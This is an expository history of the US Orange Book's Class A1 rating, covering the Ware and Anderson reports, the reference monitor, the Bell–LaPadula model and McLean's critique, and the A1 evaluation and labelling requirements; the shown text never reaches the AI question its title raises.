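# Class A1 of the Orange Book: how the highest US computer security rating traced and preserved access relationships, and whether AI components can meet such requirements

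## Why classified data needed a new kind of computer security, 1967–1973

The US government used the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, to rate the security of computer systems for classified information. A computer security center inside the National Security Agency (NSA) issued it in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) made it a departmental standard. Ratings fall into four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. Division A has a single defined class, A1 or "Verified Design", so an "A-level" system is a Class A1 system. The developer of such a system had to supply a mathematical model of the access rules, a proof that the system's design follows them, and a mapping from the design to the code.

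The demand for a new kind of computer security grew out of a problem in the late 1960s. The armed services wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, but they found no machine on the market that they could trust to keep those people's data separate.

### Levels, categories and dominance

The United States classifies defence information by how much damage its disclosure would do. The formal levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and for a computer it is convenient to count Unclassified as a fourth. A clearance, granted after a background investigation, sets the highest level a person may see. The person must also need the information for assigned duties, a condition known as need-to-know. Some information carries a further restriction, here called a category. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) gives the example of nuclear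 information in the care of the Atomic Energy Commission, which carried the mark Q whether it was Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

A level and a set of categories together form a sensitivity label. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Writing a label as a pair (L, C):

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

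Suppose an analyst holds the label Secret with the categories Nuclear and Crypto. This label dominates that of a file marked Confidential, Nuclear, because its level is higher and its categories include Nuclear, so the analyst can read the file. If a file is marked Top Secret, Crypto, neither label dominates the other, because the file's level is higher but its label lacks Nuclear. Labels therefore cannot all be ranked from lowest to highest, and a general with a Top Secret clearance may not read a Confidential file in a category the general has not been admitted to. Four levels and two categories give sixteen distinct labels, and each further category doubles the number.

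The Defense Science Board's task force used the same relation in 1970 under another name. Its "security flag" combined level, special markings and need-to-know, and one flag counted as equal to or higher than another if its holder was authorised to see information bearing the other. That definition derives the ordering from the permissions, whereas the Orange Book derives permission to read from the ordering. A machine needs the Orange Book's approach to decide a case that nobody has ruled on. The Orange Book also leaves need-to-know to separate controls that users can set themselves, but no user can waive the label rules, which are a form of mandatory access control.

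### From locked rooms to shared memory

When computers ran one job at a time, in batch systems, staff could protect classified data by locking the room, running the job, then erasing or removing the tapes before the next job started. This no longer worked with time-sharing. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts how a time-sharing computer served many people at once, through terminals that might be in other buildings, and held their programs and data together in main memory. Keeping users separate now depended on the operating system.

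Early operating systems were poor at controlling what users' programs could do. Marvin Schaefer, later one of the Orange Book's architects, learned programming in 1965 on the Q-32, a time-sharing machine in Santa Monica that had no protected memory and no instructions reserved for the operating system. His retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes the users as trainees and researchers who only wanted their work done faster. When the staff moved slow jobs into a lower-priority queue, users added pointless single-character output to their programs to look interactive. The staff added more queues, then passwords, audit logs and programs to watch for offenders. Users responded with programs that aborted or replaced the watchers. As far as Schaefer knew, nobody spied on data or maliciously damaged it, but none of the controls lasted because users' programs could alter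 them all.

Military users had to expect deliberate attacks. At a computer conference in the spring of 1967, Bernard Peters of the NSA argued that designers must treat users' programs as hostile. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, he pointed out that several products on the market stopped one program from writing to another's memory, which protects against accidents, but did not stop it from reading that memory, which is what a spy would want to do. Peters also wanted to limit unrestricted memory access to a few well-tested units of code. He estimated that a properly designed system would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra, which looks optimistic given what followed.

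In 1967 a large defence contractor was using an IBM mainframe for a classified aircraft project and proposed to sell time on it to commercial customers. The Department of Defense discovered that it had no policy for such a case. By October, a task force led by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, was working on the problem.

### The Ware report

In its February 1970 report, the task force judged that existing technology could give acceptable security in a closed environment, where every user has a clearance and works at a physically protected terminal over protected lines. It judged that the same technology could not adequately secure an open environment, with uncleared users on unprotected lines, and advised against putting classified data there unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. It also warned that software safeguards alone would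 never be enough.

Two of the task force's reasons recur throughout the later history. Operating systems were too large for anyone to test under every set of conditions. They might also contain trap doors, which are entry points that bypass the controls. A programmer might leave one in for convenience during development, an agent might plant one, or the designers might create one by failing to foresee an odd combination of circumstances. The task force could not quantify the resulting risk, and conceded that nobody had a good estimate of the paper system's risk either.

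The Defense Science Board's recommendations partly adapted office practice to computers. The Board wanted a file assembled from several others to take at least the highest classification among them, and possibly a higher one, since a calculated weapon range may be more sensitive than the figures used to calculate it. It also wanted the system to log every relevant transaction automatically, including each login, each grant of access to a file, each change of classification, and the actions of the security officer.

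Ware's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) had less effect than its contents deserved. It was classified Confidential until October 1975, and civil agencies and most of the industry never saw it. In a foreword to the public edition, which Rand printed in 1979, Ware explained that classifying the whole report had seemed prudent because government agencies had taken part. The task force had also found that existing directives banned shared systems for classified work altogether, and it asked for a change so that people could gain experience with such systems. The Defense Department responded with a directive in 1972 and a manual in 1973 that set uniform rules. Roger Schell, then an Air Force major, thought the report described the problems well but offered almost no solutions.

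### Why patching did not work

The obvious remedy was to hire people to break into a system and then fix the flaws they had used. In the interview *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, Schell told Muehlhauser that the failure of this "penetrate and patch" approach in the late 1960s helped prompt the Ware report. In 1972 Schell commissioned a second study from a panel organised by the consultant James Anderson. The panel explained in detail why the approach had failed.

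Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes an attack on a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The operators knew that unrestricted programming was dangerous, so they had taken assembly language away from terminal users and left them BASIC and a cut-down FORTRAN without subroutines or file access. The attackers used a FORTRAN statement that jumps to a location held in a variable. The compiler did not distinguish variables used for this purpose from ordinary integers. The attackers stored machine instructions in an array as numbers and set an integer to a value that the machine would execute as a jump to that array. They then used the jump statement with that integer, which let them run code of their own choosing.

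Next, the attackers requested catalogue entries that did not exist from the file system. To look up each name, GCOS III read part of its master catalogue, including users' identifiers and passwords, into a work area in the requesting program's own memory. It then returned an error message without clearing the work area. The attackers could read the passwords there and pose as any user, and the method left no trace.

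Each step used a feature that looked harmless, and the operators had already closed the routes they could see. According to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, such patches tend to hide the ways in without removing the underlying weakness, and the manufacturer's next update may open new ones. Anderson adds that no known "tiger team", a group of authorized attackers, had ever failed to break in, which is strong evidence that the systems of the day were insecure. The panel's more lasting point was that a team's failure would leave the system's security unknown, since another team might be cleverer. Testing by attack can therefore reveal weaknesses but cannot show that a system is secure.

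### The reference monitor

According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the panel estimated that the lack of multilevel systems, which serve users with different clearances at once, cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme. Two commands estimated that less than one percent of the data in their planned systems was classified, but even that small share meant they had to seek controls over all of it.

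The panel started from two terms. A subject is anything that can gain access to the system's resources; in later usage, and here, it is an active program acting for a user. An object is what the subject gains access to, such as a file, and more exactly a container of information. One can picture the permissions as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the kinds of access allowed, such as read or write. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access against that table. Anderson set three requirements for it:

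1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing, as the Q-32's staff had found.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the checks suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

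GCOS III failed all three requirements. The hardware confined a user's program to its own memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and the successful penetrations showed that it could not protect itself.

The third requirement means moving security functions out of the body of the operating system into a small core, the security kernel, which is the software part of the reference monitor together with its access controls. In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, Weissman had already set the goal of isolating the security mechanism so that people could check that it was correct. The Orange Book uses a wider term, the trusted computing base (TCB), for all the hardware, firmware and software on which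 enforcement of the policy depends. The TCB includes the kernel, the processor beneath it, and programs such as the one that checks passwords at login. The main attraction of the scheme is that everything outside the TCB can be faulty or hostile without breaking the policy.

In 1972 the panel still called the concept a hypothesis. No one had built a general-purpose system this way, and the claim that the security-critical part would be small rested on an argument about newer hardware that could check each memory reference by itself. The panel left proof of a user's identity, physical protection, secure communication lines and faulty hardware outside the concept. It also worried about the people building the system, because even a perfect kernel would not help if the compiler that translated it contained a trap door.

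### Tracing and preserving access relationships

The purpose of the monitor, in the panel's words, was to enforce "the authorized access relationships between subjects and objects". Two different obligations follow.

Tracing these relationships means, first, showing that policy, specification and code match. The panel wanted a proof that the model is secure, then a demonstration at every stage from model to design to implementation that nothing had departed from it. Tracing also means recording who made each access. The Ware task force's logs were meant to do this, and the Department of Defense later required audit records by which actions affecting security "can be traced to the responsible party". The matching happens mostly before a system goes into service, and the recording happens afterwards. The records are reliable only if the system identifies users correctly. Once the GCOS III attackers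 had other people's passwords, even a perfect log would have recorded their actions under the wrong names.

Preserving access relationships means keeping every access within policy as the system runs, changes and exports data. A proof about the system as delivered does not cover the system after an unauthorised modification, so the Orange Book requires continuous protection of the trusted mechanisms throughout their life. Labels must also stay with exported data. When a system writes a file to a device that handles several security levels, it must write the label to the same physical medium, because without the label the next machine has no way to identify a Secret file as Secret.

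### The Trojan horse

A reference monitor enforces whatever permissions its table holds, but the obvious permissions don't stop a program from leaking the files its user can open. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of the Anderson panel, identified this threat, which the panel called a Trojan horse. A Trojan horse is a program that people run because it is useful, but that has a hidden function serving someone else. In Anderson's example, a text editor has to open its user's files and can then copy them to a file the attacker can read.

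Suppose the analyst from the earlier example edits a Secret file with such a program. The editor runs as a subject acting for the analyst, so it may read the Secret file and write to any file the analyst may write to, including an unclassified one. It copies the Secret text into an unclassified file, which an uncleared attacker later opens. The reference monitor has checked every access and found each one authorised, and nobody has opened a file marked above their own clearance.

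The rules for paper documents never had to address this problem. An analyst can read a Secret document in the morning and write an unclassified memo in the afternoon because an investigation has given grounds to trust the analyst to keep Secret information out of the memo. The clearance covers the analyst but not the text editor, whose author may be unknown, and the program can leak the file even if the analyst obeys every regulation.

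The Anderson panel treated the attack largely as a failure of procedure, possible only at installations that were careless about the programs they accepted, though it admitted that too many were. A rule about where information may go is a stronger defence because nobody has to judge the program. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system used in the Pentagon during the Vietnam War, already had such a rule. It labelled anything a user created or changed with the highest level and all the categories of the files opened in that session, so the editor's stolen copy would have been marked Secret.

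The rule was also a nuisance. Schaefer, who wrote a mathematical formulation of ADEPT-50's policy in 1967, recalls users closing a file and finding that they could not reopen it because its label had risen during the session. The list of people allowed to see a new file also shrank to those who could see everything its author had opened, and soon only the author was left. The Air Force's modellers later replaced the rising label with a fixed restriction on writing, the *-property.

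## The Bell–LaPadula model: access relationships as a state that must stay secure, 1973–1988

The fixed restriction on writing came from a mathematical model that D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the Air Force at MITRE, a research corporation in Bedford, Massachusetts. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a general model of a computer system, with precise notions of "security" and "compromise". Later volumes refined the model, and a consolidated 1976 report applied it to Multics, a time-sharing operating system that keeps its files in a tree of directories. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) lists six designs and prototypes based on the model or modifications of it.

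The model treats a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next as programs make requests. Bell and LaPadula defined what makes a state secure, then looked for conditions on each step that would keep the system secure for as long as it runs.

### What a state records

A state has four parts, (b, M, f, H):

- b is the set of current accesses. Each member is a triple (s, o, x), meaning that subject s now has access to object o in mode x.
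- M is the access matrix, the Anderson panel's table of permissions. M[s, o] is its cell for subject s and object o.
- f consists of three functions that assign labels. Here clearance(s) is the highest label at which s may work, current(s) is the label at which it is working now, and class(o) is the label of object o. A subject's clearance always dominates its current level.
- H is the object hierarchy, which gives the objects directly beneath each object.

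The four access modes differ in whether they allow observing an object's contents and whether they allow altering them. Read (r) allows only observing, append (a) only altering, write (w) both, and execute (e) neither. Bell and LaPadula noted in a footnote that execute is an idealisation, since on real hardware the results of running a program reveal something about its contents.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) added the hierarchy to fit Multics. No object may have two parents and no chain of objects may form a loop, so the hierarchy is a tree. Write access to a directory includes the ability to change permissions on the objects directly beneath it. Bell also argued that an object's label should never be lower than its parent's. Multics reaches a file through the directories above it, so uncleared users could not reach an Unclassified file inside a Secret directory. Directories need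 their own labels because they contain file names, which can themselves be secret.

The state does not describe what the files contain. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model in modern notation and found that it assumes, without saying so, that the hardware enforces b. An operation's results must depend only on objects its user may observe, and the operation must change only objects its user may alter. The reference monitor is responsible for this enforcement, and the model governs which accesses the monitor should allow.

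### Three properties of a secure state

Writing ≥ for "dominates", a state is secure if it has all three of the following properties.

**Simple security property.** For every (s, o, x) in b where x is r or w:

clearance(s) ≥ class(o)

No subject observes an object above its clearance. This is the rule for paper documents.

**\*-property** (pronounced "star property"). For every (s, o, x) in b where s is an untrusted subject:

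- if x = r, then current(s) ≥ class(o)
- if x = w, then current(s) = class(o)
- if x = a, then class(o) ≥ current(s)

An untrusted subject can observe objects only at or below its current level and alter objects only at or above it. Information can therefore move up through the subject but not down.

**Discretionary security property.** For every (s, o, x) in b:

x ∈ M[s, o]

The matrix must permit every current access. Bell and LaPadula meant this to represent informal need-to-know.

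The \*-property originally required every object a subject was altering to dominate every object it was observing, so each new request had to be checked against everything the subject had open. Bell noticed that if a subject has write access to several objects, this rule forces them all to have the same label, and every object the subject reads must be at or below that label. Recording the label as the subject's current level replaced the long check with a single comparison.

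### Four requests

Suppose subject E is a text editor running for an analyst whose clearance is Secret with the categories Nuclear and Crypto. The analyst is working at a lower current level, Secret with Nuclear only. Subject D is a mail program running for an uncleared clerk, so its clearance and current level are both Unclassified. The matrix M for these two subjects and three objects is as follows.

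| | plan (Confidential, Nuclear) | draft (Secret, Nuclear) | notice (Unclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | r | r, w | r, a |
| D | none | a | r |

The access set b starts empty, and the programs make four requests in turn.

| Request | Decision | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. E requests r to plan | Granted: E's current level dominates the plan's label | {(E, plan, r)} |
| 2. E requests w to draft | Granted: the two labels are equal | {(E, plan, r), (E, draft, w)} |
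| 3. E requests a to notice | Refused: the notice's label does not dominate E's current level | {(E, plan, r), (E, draft, w)} |
| 4. D requests a to draft | Granted: the draft's label dominates D's current level | {(E, plan, r), (E, draft, w), (D, draft, a)} |

Request 3 is the Trojan horse attack. The matrix permits the access, and the simple security property does not apply to appending, so only the \*-property blocks it.

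The model allows request 4, in which an uncleared clerk's program adds text to a Secret file it cannot read. This discloses no secrets, but the labels don't stop the program from filling the file with rubbish, because the model deals only with disclosure. Landwehr credits Biba with a later extension that covers unauthorised modification.

### The Basic Security Theorem

A system is secure if every state it can reach is secure. The Basic Security Theorem reduces this to a condition on the starting state and a condition on single steps. Let b be the access set before an action, and let b\*, M\* and f\* be the access set, matrix and labels after it. The system is secure exactly when its initial state is secure and every action it can take meets two conditions:

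1. Every access in b\* that was not in b satisfies the three properties under M\* and f\*.
2. Every access in b that would violate one of the properties under M\* and f\* is missing from b\*.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. Call the successive states z₀, z₁, z₂, …. The initial state z₀ is secure by assumption. Suppose zₙ₋₁ is secure, and take any access in the access set of zₙ. If the access is new, it satisfies the properties by condition 1. If it is left over from zₙ₋₁, it satisfies them because condition 2 would otherwise have removed it. Therefore zₙ is secure, and by induction every state is secure.

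Conversely, suppose every reachable state is secure. Then z₀ is secure, and after any action every access in b\*, new or old, satisfies the properties, so both conditions hold.

The printed theorem contained a small error. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* noted in 1985 that the original definition of a secure system placed no restriction on the initial state, z₀. A system could therefore start in an insecure state, move to a secure one and still count as secure. Bell's *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* conceded in 1988 that the error was "real but not devastating".

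A designer checks the operations, which the model calls rules, one at a time. The rule get-read, for example, compares the object's label with the subject's clearance and current level, checks the matrix, and either adds one triple to b or leaves the state unchanged. A rule that only removes access cannot break security, and if a rule adds access without changing labels or permissions, the designer needs to check only what it adds. Bell and LaPadula verified eleven rules modelled on those of Multics.

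### Changing labels

Condition 2 exists because an access can be proper when the system grants it and become improper later. If someone raises the plan's label to Top Secret while the editor has the plan open, the editor is then reading above its clearance.

The tranquility principle removes the problem by restricting changes to labels. Landwehr states it as a ban on changing the classification of an active object. Bell distinguishes strong tranquility, in which the labels of objects never change after the initial state, from weak tranquility, in which they change only at the explicit request of a subject authorized to change them.

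Strong tranquility is too rigid for most offices, where the classification of documents often changes. One of the eleven Multics rules therefore lets a subject change an object's label. An untrusted subject may only raise it, any subject observing the object must be working at a level that dominates the new label, and the resulting state must satisfy the \*-property. Rushby noticed that the rule would still preserve security, as Bell and LaPadula defined it, without the ban on untrusted downgrading, but he called that ban "utterly essential" to any real security.

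Subjects can change their current level too. After request 3, the analyst could close the plan and the draft, drop to Unclassified and open the notice for appending. Each state would be secure, but if the editor still held the plan's text in memory, it could write that text into the notice. McLean (1987) pointed out in *Reasoning About Security Models* that if programs have no memory, the \*-property is stricter than it needs to be, because writing down is harmless when nothing higher is open at the same time. If they do have memory, letting them lower their level freely is dangerous. McLean could make sense of the model only by assuming that a program keeps what it has read until its level changes and then loses it, which an implementer would have to bring about by other means.

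Even a program that retains no memory of what it read can leak information while following the label rules. Rushby describes a Trojan horse that reads a Secret file and then opens some Unclassified files but not others, in a pattern that encodes the secret. It closes the Secret file, drops to Unclassified, decodes the secret from which files are still open, and writes it down. This is an early example of a covert channel, a path for information through something not meant to carry it.

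### Why a print spooler must be a trusted subject

Some useful programs cannot obey the \*-property. A print spooler takes files from users at every level, queues them and sends them to a shared printer. To read a Top Secret file, it must run at Top Secret. The \*-property then bars it from altering anything at a lower level, so it cannot delete a finished Confidential job from the queue or notify the Confidential user that the job has printed.

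The printer is also a problem, because Bell's model treats line printers as objects. If the printer is labeled Top Secret, the spooler may send it every file, but a Confidential memo then comes out as Top Secret output. If the printer is labeled Confidential, a spooler working at Top Secret may not send it anything. A separate spooler for each label would obey the rule, but something would still have to share one printer among them.

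In 1974, Bell addressed this problem by exempting some subjects from the \*-property. The original case for the property assumed that any subject able to mix information of different levels might do so. Bell wrote that this overlooked subjects "which will never mix information of different security levels". The refined model divides subjects into trusted and untrusted and applies the \*-property only to the untrusted ones. The simple security and discretionary properties still apply to all subjects. A subject qualifies for the exemption only if someone demonstrates that it will not cause the kind of leak the \*-property is meant to prevent. For the spooler, that means showing that it never puts one user's text into another's output and always labels pages correctly.

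The exemption means that each exempt program must itself be shown to be secure, because the model no longer guarantees it. Landwehr considered this the model's main practical weakness. Only a trusted subject can downgrade a document or remove its sensitive parts so that it can have a lower label, and the model gives little guidance on which programs should be trusted. Designers had to choose between a system that was too restrictive to be useful and one that relied heavily on trusted code.

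That code is also harder to verify than it looks. Rushby reports a case Taylor described, in which a trusted program copies text from one Confidential file to another. While it runs, a second subject raises the source file's label to Secret and writes Secret text into it. The trusted program, written on the assumption that neither label would change, then copies the Secret text into the Confidential file. Refusing to relabel any object that a subject has open would prevent this.

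### Whether a right can leak

The protection provided by the discretionary property depends on the matrix, which users can change by giving each other permissions. A file's owner may want to know whether a series of such grants could ever let a particular person read the file.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked this question about access matrices in general. Their model of a protection system has finite sets of rights and commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed sequence of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. One command might let a process create a file and become its owner, and another might let the owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from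 a given matrix, can enter a given right in a cell that did not have it before.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for arbitrary protection systems. The proof uses an access matrix to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and the rights in that subject's cells record the symbol on the square, its neighbour, and whether the machine is reading it. Each move of the machine becomes a command. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety could therefore also decide whether any program ever halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

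It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, or to find an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave one for systems in which every command performs a single step, though they admitted that these are "not terribly realistic", since a process could not create a file and become its owner in one command. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, showed that the accompanying proof wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored, a mistake several textbooks had repeated. Their corrected proof still shows that the restricted problem is NP-complete, which means that no fast algorithm for it is known.

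Take-grant systems escape the result more convincingly, because their rules are fixed in advance. They represent the matrix as a graph in which an arrow from A to B carries A's rights over B. Two of the rights concern other rights:

- If A has "take" over B, A can acquire any right that B holds.
- If A has "grant" over B, A can give B any right that A holds.

The other rules create nodes and remove rights. Landwehr reports that A can acquire a right to B only if somebody already has that right and a path of a certain form connects A and B in the graph. A program can check both conditions in time proportional to the graph's size.

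The analysis assumes that anyone who can pass on a right eventually will. Critics complained that, on a real system, it would show that every subject could reach every object.

Labels remove the need to predict who will give access to whom, because the simple security property keeps an uncleared subject from reading a Secret file however users change the access matrix. This protection holds only while the labels stay unchanged, and McLean's criticism was based on that condition.

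### McLean's objection

By the early 1980s some specialists were citing the Basic Security Theorem as a reason to trust systems based on the model. McLean, of the Naval Research Laboratory, thought it was no reason at all. His 1985 note replaces the \*-property with roughly its reverse, the †-property, which Marvin Schaefer had devised and challenged him to try. Under the †-property, a subject may write to an object only if the subject's current level dominates the object's label. A program could then copy Secret files into unclassified ones or, in McLean's example, into the *Washington Post*. The Basic Security Theorem still holds for this model, with the same proof.

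This works because the induction holds for any property. If a system starts in a state with the property and every step preserves it, every later state has it too. Rushby drew the same conclusion, and added that Bell and LaPadula made no further use of the theorem. They had wanted to show only that security is inductive, so that checking each new state is enough. McLean acknowledged this too, and directed the complaint mostly at those who had confused proving the theorem with the much harder job of proving that a real system meets a sensible definition of security.

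The 1985 note does not challenge the original three properties, but McLean did so in 1987 with System Z. This system starts in a secure state and performs only one kind of action. Whenever a subject requests any access, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access.

Suppose System Z receives request 3 from the example. It reduces every label to Unclassified and adds (E, notice, a) to b. All three accesses in b now satisfy all three properties, because the labels are equal and the matrix permits each access. If D then requests to read the draft, System Z grants that too. Everyone can read everything, yet every state is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition.

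McLean concluded that an adequate definition of security cannot rest on secure states alone and must also restrict the steps between them. In his own attempt at a definition, an action that grants access cannot also change labels or permissions, which rules out System Z. He admitted that it still let someone lower a file's label while nobody had the file open. A two-step System Z, which lowers the file's label in one action and grants access to a permitted but uncleared reader in the next, would therefore pass.

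Some readers replied that the model had always implied tranquility. McLean answered that the 1976 report does not mention tranquility and that its relabelling rule violates it. Others regarded the eleven Multics rules as part of the definition, but the report calls them "one specific solution". McLean compared this to giving (3, 4) as an example of a point five units from the origin. Its coordinates add up to seven, but those of other such points need not.

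### Bell's reply

Bell answered in 1988 that McLean had misunderstood the purpose of a model. Newton's theory of gravitation leaves out nuclear forces because it doesn't need them to describe the motion of the planets. Similarly, the Bell–LaPadula model defines "secure" as the combination of three aspects of security, and the designer must judge whether they are enough. A designer who objects to System Z's action can forbid it by adding tranquility, which Bell traced to the first volume of 1973.

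Bell also argued that somebody might want an action like System Z's. For example, forward observers might carry a computer into the field on their backs. If the enemy is about to overrun them, the computer must overwrite every file and then relabel them all as Unclassified. Someone modelling this design would find System Z's action among its rules and ask the designer, "Is that what you meant?" On this view, the model serves its purpose by prompting that question.

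The example is a good one, but it also supports McLean's argument. Relabelling the files is safe only because the machine has overwritten them first, and Bell notes that the overwriting does not appear in the model. A field computer that erases its secrets and one that publishes them can therefore go through the same sequence of modelled states, and someone has to look outside the model to tell them apart.

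Bell argued more convincingly that one counterexample does not prove that every definition based on secure states must fail. But the counterexample is easy to generalise to models like this one. If labels are part of the state, and a state in which everything is Unclassified and open to all counts as secure, then a definition based only on states cannot rule out a jump into that state.

McLean therefore showed that conforming to the three properties does not by itself keep secrets from uncleared users. This mattered in practice because the Orange Book relied on a formal model of this kind for its highest class and described the \*-property as sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. Bell showed that the model can still be used to examine a design if someone separately decides which label changes the system should allow. A developer who wants the stronger guarantee has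 to write that decision into the definition of security and prove that every operation respects it.

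## What the Orange Book demanded of a Class A1 system, 1979–1985

Buyers needed a way to tell which products followed a model of secure access, but in the late 1970s the Department of Defense had no agreed scale for rating products and no permanent office to do the rating. Schaefer recalls that the department's own special-purpose systems were also becoming harder to maintain as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and developers moved on to other projects. In 1977 the department began its Computer Security Initiative to encourage manufacturers to build trusted systems as part of their ordinary product lines. The government would evaluate these systems and buy them as it bought any other computer.

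In *DoD Computer Security Evaluation Center* (1981), Claytor, the deputy secretary of defense, made the director of the NSA responsible for evaluation from 1 January 1981. He noted that the services and agencies had some concern about working relationships within the proposed center but did not doubt the need for it. According to Schaefer, a directive authorised the center in February and it was formed at the NSA in July, with Melville Klein as director and Roger Schell, by then a colonel, as deputy. The center evaluated commercial products for free and published the ratings in an Evaluated Products List, which vendors could advertise and procurement officers could cite.

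### From Nibaldi's levels to the Orange Book's classes

The rating scale began at MITRE. Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, judged a system on its policy (the access rules), its mechanisms (the features that enforce them) and its assurance (the evidence that the mechanisms work). The proposal had seven levels:

- Level 0, No Protection
- Level 1, Limited Controlled Sharing
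- Level 2, Extensive Mandatory Security
- Level 3, Structured Protection Mechanism
- Level 4, Design Correspondence
- Level 5, Implementation Correspondence
- Level 6, Object Code Analysis

The top three levels differ mainly in how far formal verification reaches. At level 4 it covers the design, at level 5 the software that implements the design, and at level 6 the object code that the machine runs.

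Some specialists opposed a single scale. Anne-Marie Claybrook, also of MITRE, proposed that developers choose requirements for each application from separate sets covering policy, mechanism and assurance. A system that only processes fixed transactions, for instance, might not need everything in Nibaldi's level 4. Schaefer, who took part in the debate, credits Schell with settling it. Schell argued that procurement officers knew how to specify purchases but not how to compare technical designs, so they needed an ordered list of ratings from which they could pick a minimum. After Multics received a B2 rating, however, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, because essentially no other product could compete.

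Daniel Edwards, who had identified the Trojan horse threat a decade earlier, suggested ratings like those of bonds, with a letter for the division and a number for the class within it. The lowest class in each division is numbered 1, so nobody could later add a weaker class beneath C1, B1 or A1.

| Class | What it adds to the class below | Nearest Nibaldi level |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; this class is for systems that failed to reach a higher one | 0 |
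| C1 | Passwords, and permissions that users set on their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records that identify individual users | 1 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 2 |
| B2 | Labels on all resources, a formal policy model and a search for covert channels | 3 |
| B3 | A TCB simple enough to meet the reference monitor requirements, alarms and trusted recovery | 3 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, verified against the model, and trusted distribution | 4 |

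The match with Nibaldi's levels is only approximate. For example, Nibaldi first required auditing of some covert channels at level 4, whereas the Orange Book requires it at B2. Levels 5 and 6 have no counterpart, because the drafters removed a proposed Class A2 for verified code in January 1983.

The center stopped changing the text after August 1983, although early evaluations were exposing flaws in it. Its managers wanted the services and agencies to agree on the existing wording so that it could become a departmental standard, which did not happen until December 1985. Schaefer found it painful to defend criteria that the center knew were flawed.

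### More evidence, the same functions

A Class A1 system has no security functions that a Class B3 system lacks. The Department of Defense calls the two classes "functionally equivalent" and requires stronger evidence for A1. It lists five criteria for verifying the design:

1. The developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, with a mathematical proof that the model is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
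2. The developer must write a formal top-level specification (FTLS), which is a mathematical description of what each TCB operation does, including its errors and effects. The FTLS must also cover the hardware or firmware that keeps programs in separate domains.
3. The developer must show that the FTLS is consistent with the model, using formal techniques where verification tools exist and informal ones elsewhere.
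4. The developer must show informally that the hardware, firmware and software are consistent with the FTLS, and must map the elements of one to the elements of the other.
5. The developer must use formal techniques to look for covert channels, though informal ones are acceptable for channels that depend on timing. Any channel that remains needs a justification.

A B3 developer also needs a formal model, but may describe the design informally and give a "convincing argument" that the description agrees with the model.

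The extra evidence was meant to make up for the limits of testing that the Anderson panel had described, but the center still attacked the systems it evaluated. For Division A, the testing team needed at least three people with computer science degrees or the equivalent. Two of them had to have tested another system before, and one had to be able to do work as hard as adding a device driver to the system under test. The team had to devise at least 25 tests, compared with 15 for Division B, and spend at least three months on the work. It could use the mapping from the FTLS to the source code to decide where to attack. To pass, an A1 system, like a B3 system, could have no design flaws and only a few correctable implementation flaws.

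### Labels inside the system

Most of the requirements that keep access relationships intact first appear in lower classes, and an A1 system must meet them all. They begin with labels, because the access rules compare labels and cannot be applied to anything without one. Class B1 lets the developer restrict the controls to a defined subset of subjects and objects. From B2 upwards, every resource that a program outside the TCB can reach, directly or indirectly, must have a label, including devices and read-only memory. Otherwise a program running at Secret could leave data in an unlabelled resource for an uncleared user's program to collect.

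Data can also arrive without a label, perhaps on a tape from an older machine. The system must then obtain the data's level from an authorised user and be able to record that it did so. This prevents a program from importing a Secret file as Unclassified, and if a person mislabels the file, the record shows who did it. Each device also has a minimum and a maximum level to suit its surroundings, so that Top Secret text does not appear on a terminal in a room secured only for Secret.

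Before the TCB reassigns a disk block or an area of memory from one program to another, it must revoke all earlier access to that storage and make the old contents unavailable, even in encrypted form. Otherwise, a program could collect secrets by requesting storage and reading what was already there, much as the GCOS III attackers had collected passwords.

### Labels on data that leaves the system

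To keep labels with exported data, the TCB treats each communication channel and device as single-level or multilevel. On a multilevel channel, the protocol must pair every label unambiguously with its data, so that a Secret message cannot arrive with an Unclassified message's label. A single-level channel need not carry labels, because an authorised user has designated one level for everything on it. Only a person can change a channel's type, and the TCB must be able to record the change. If programs could change it, a Trojan horse could make a multilevel channel single-level Unclassified and send Secret files over it.

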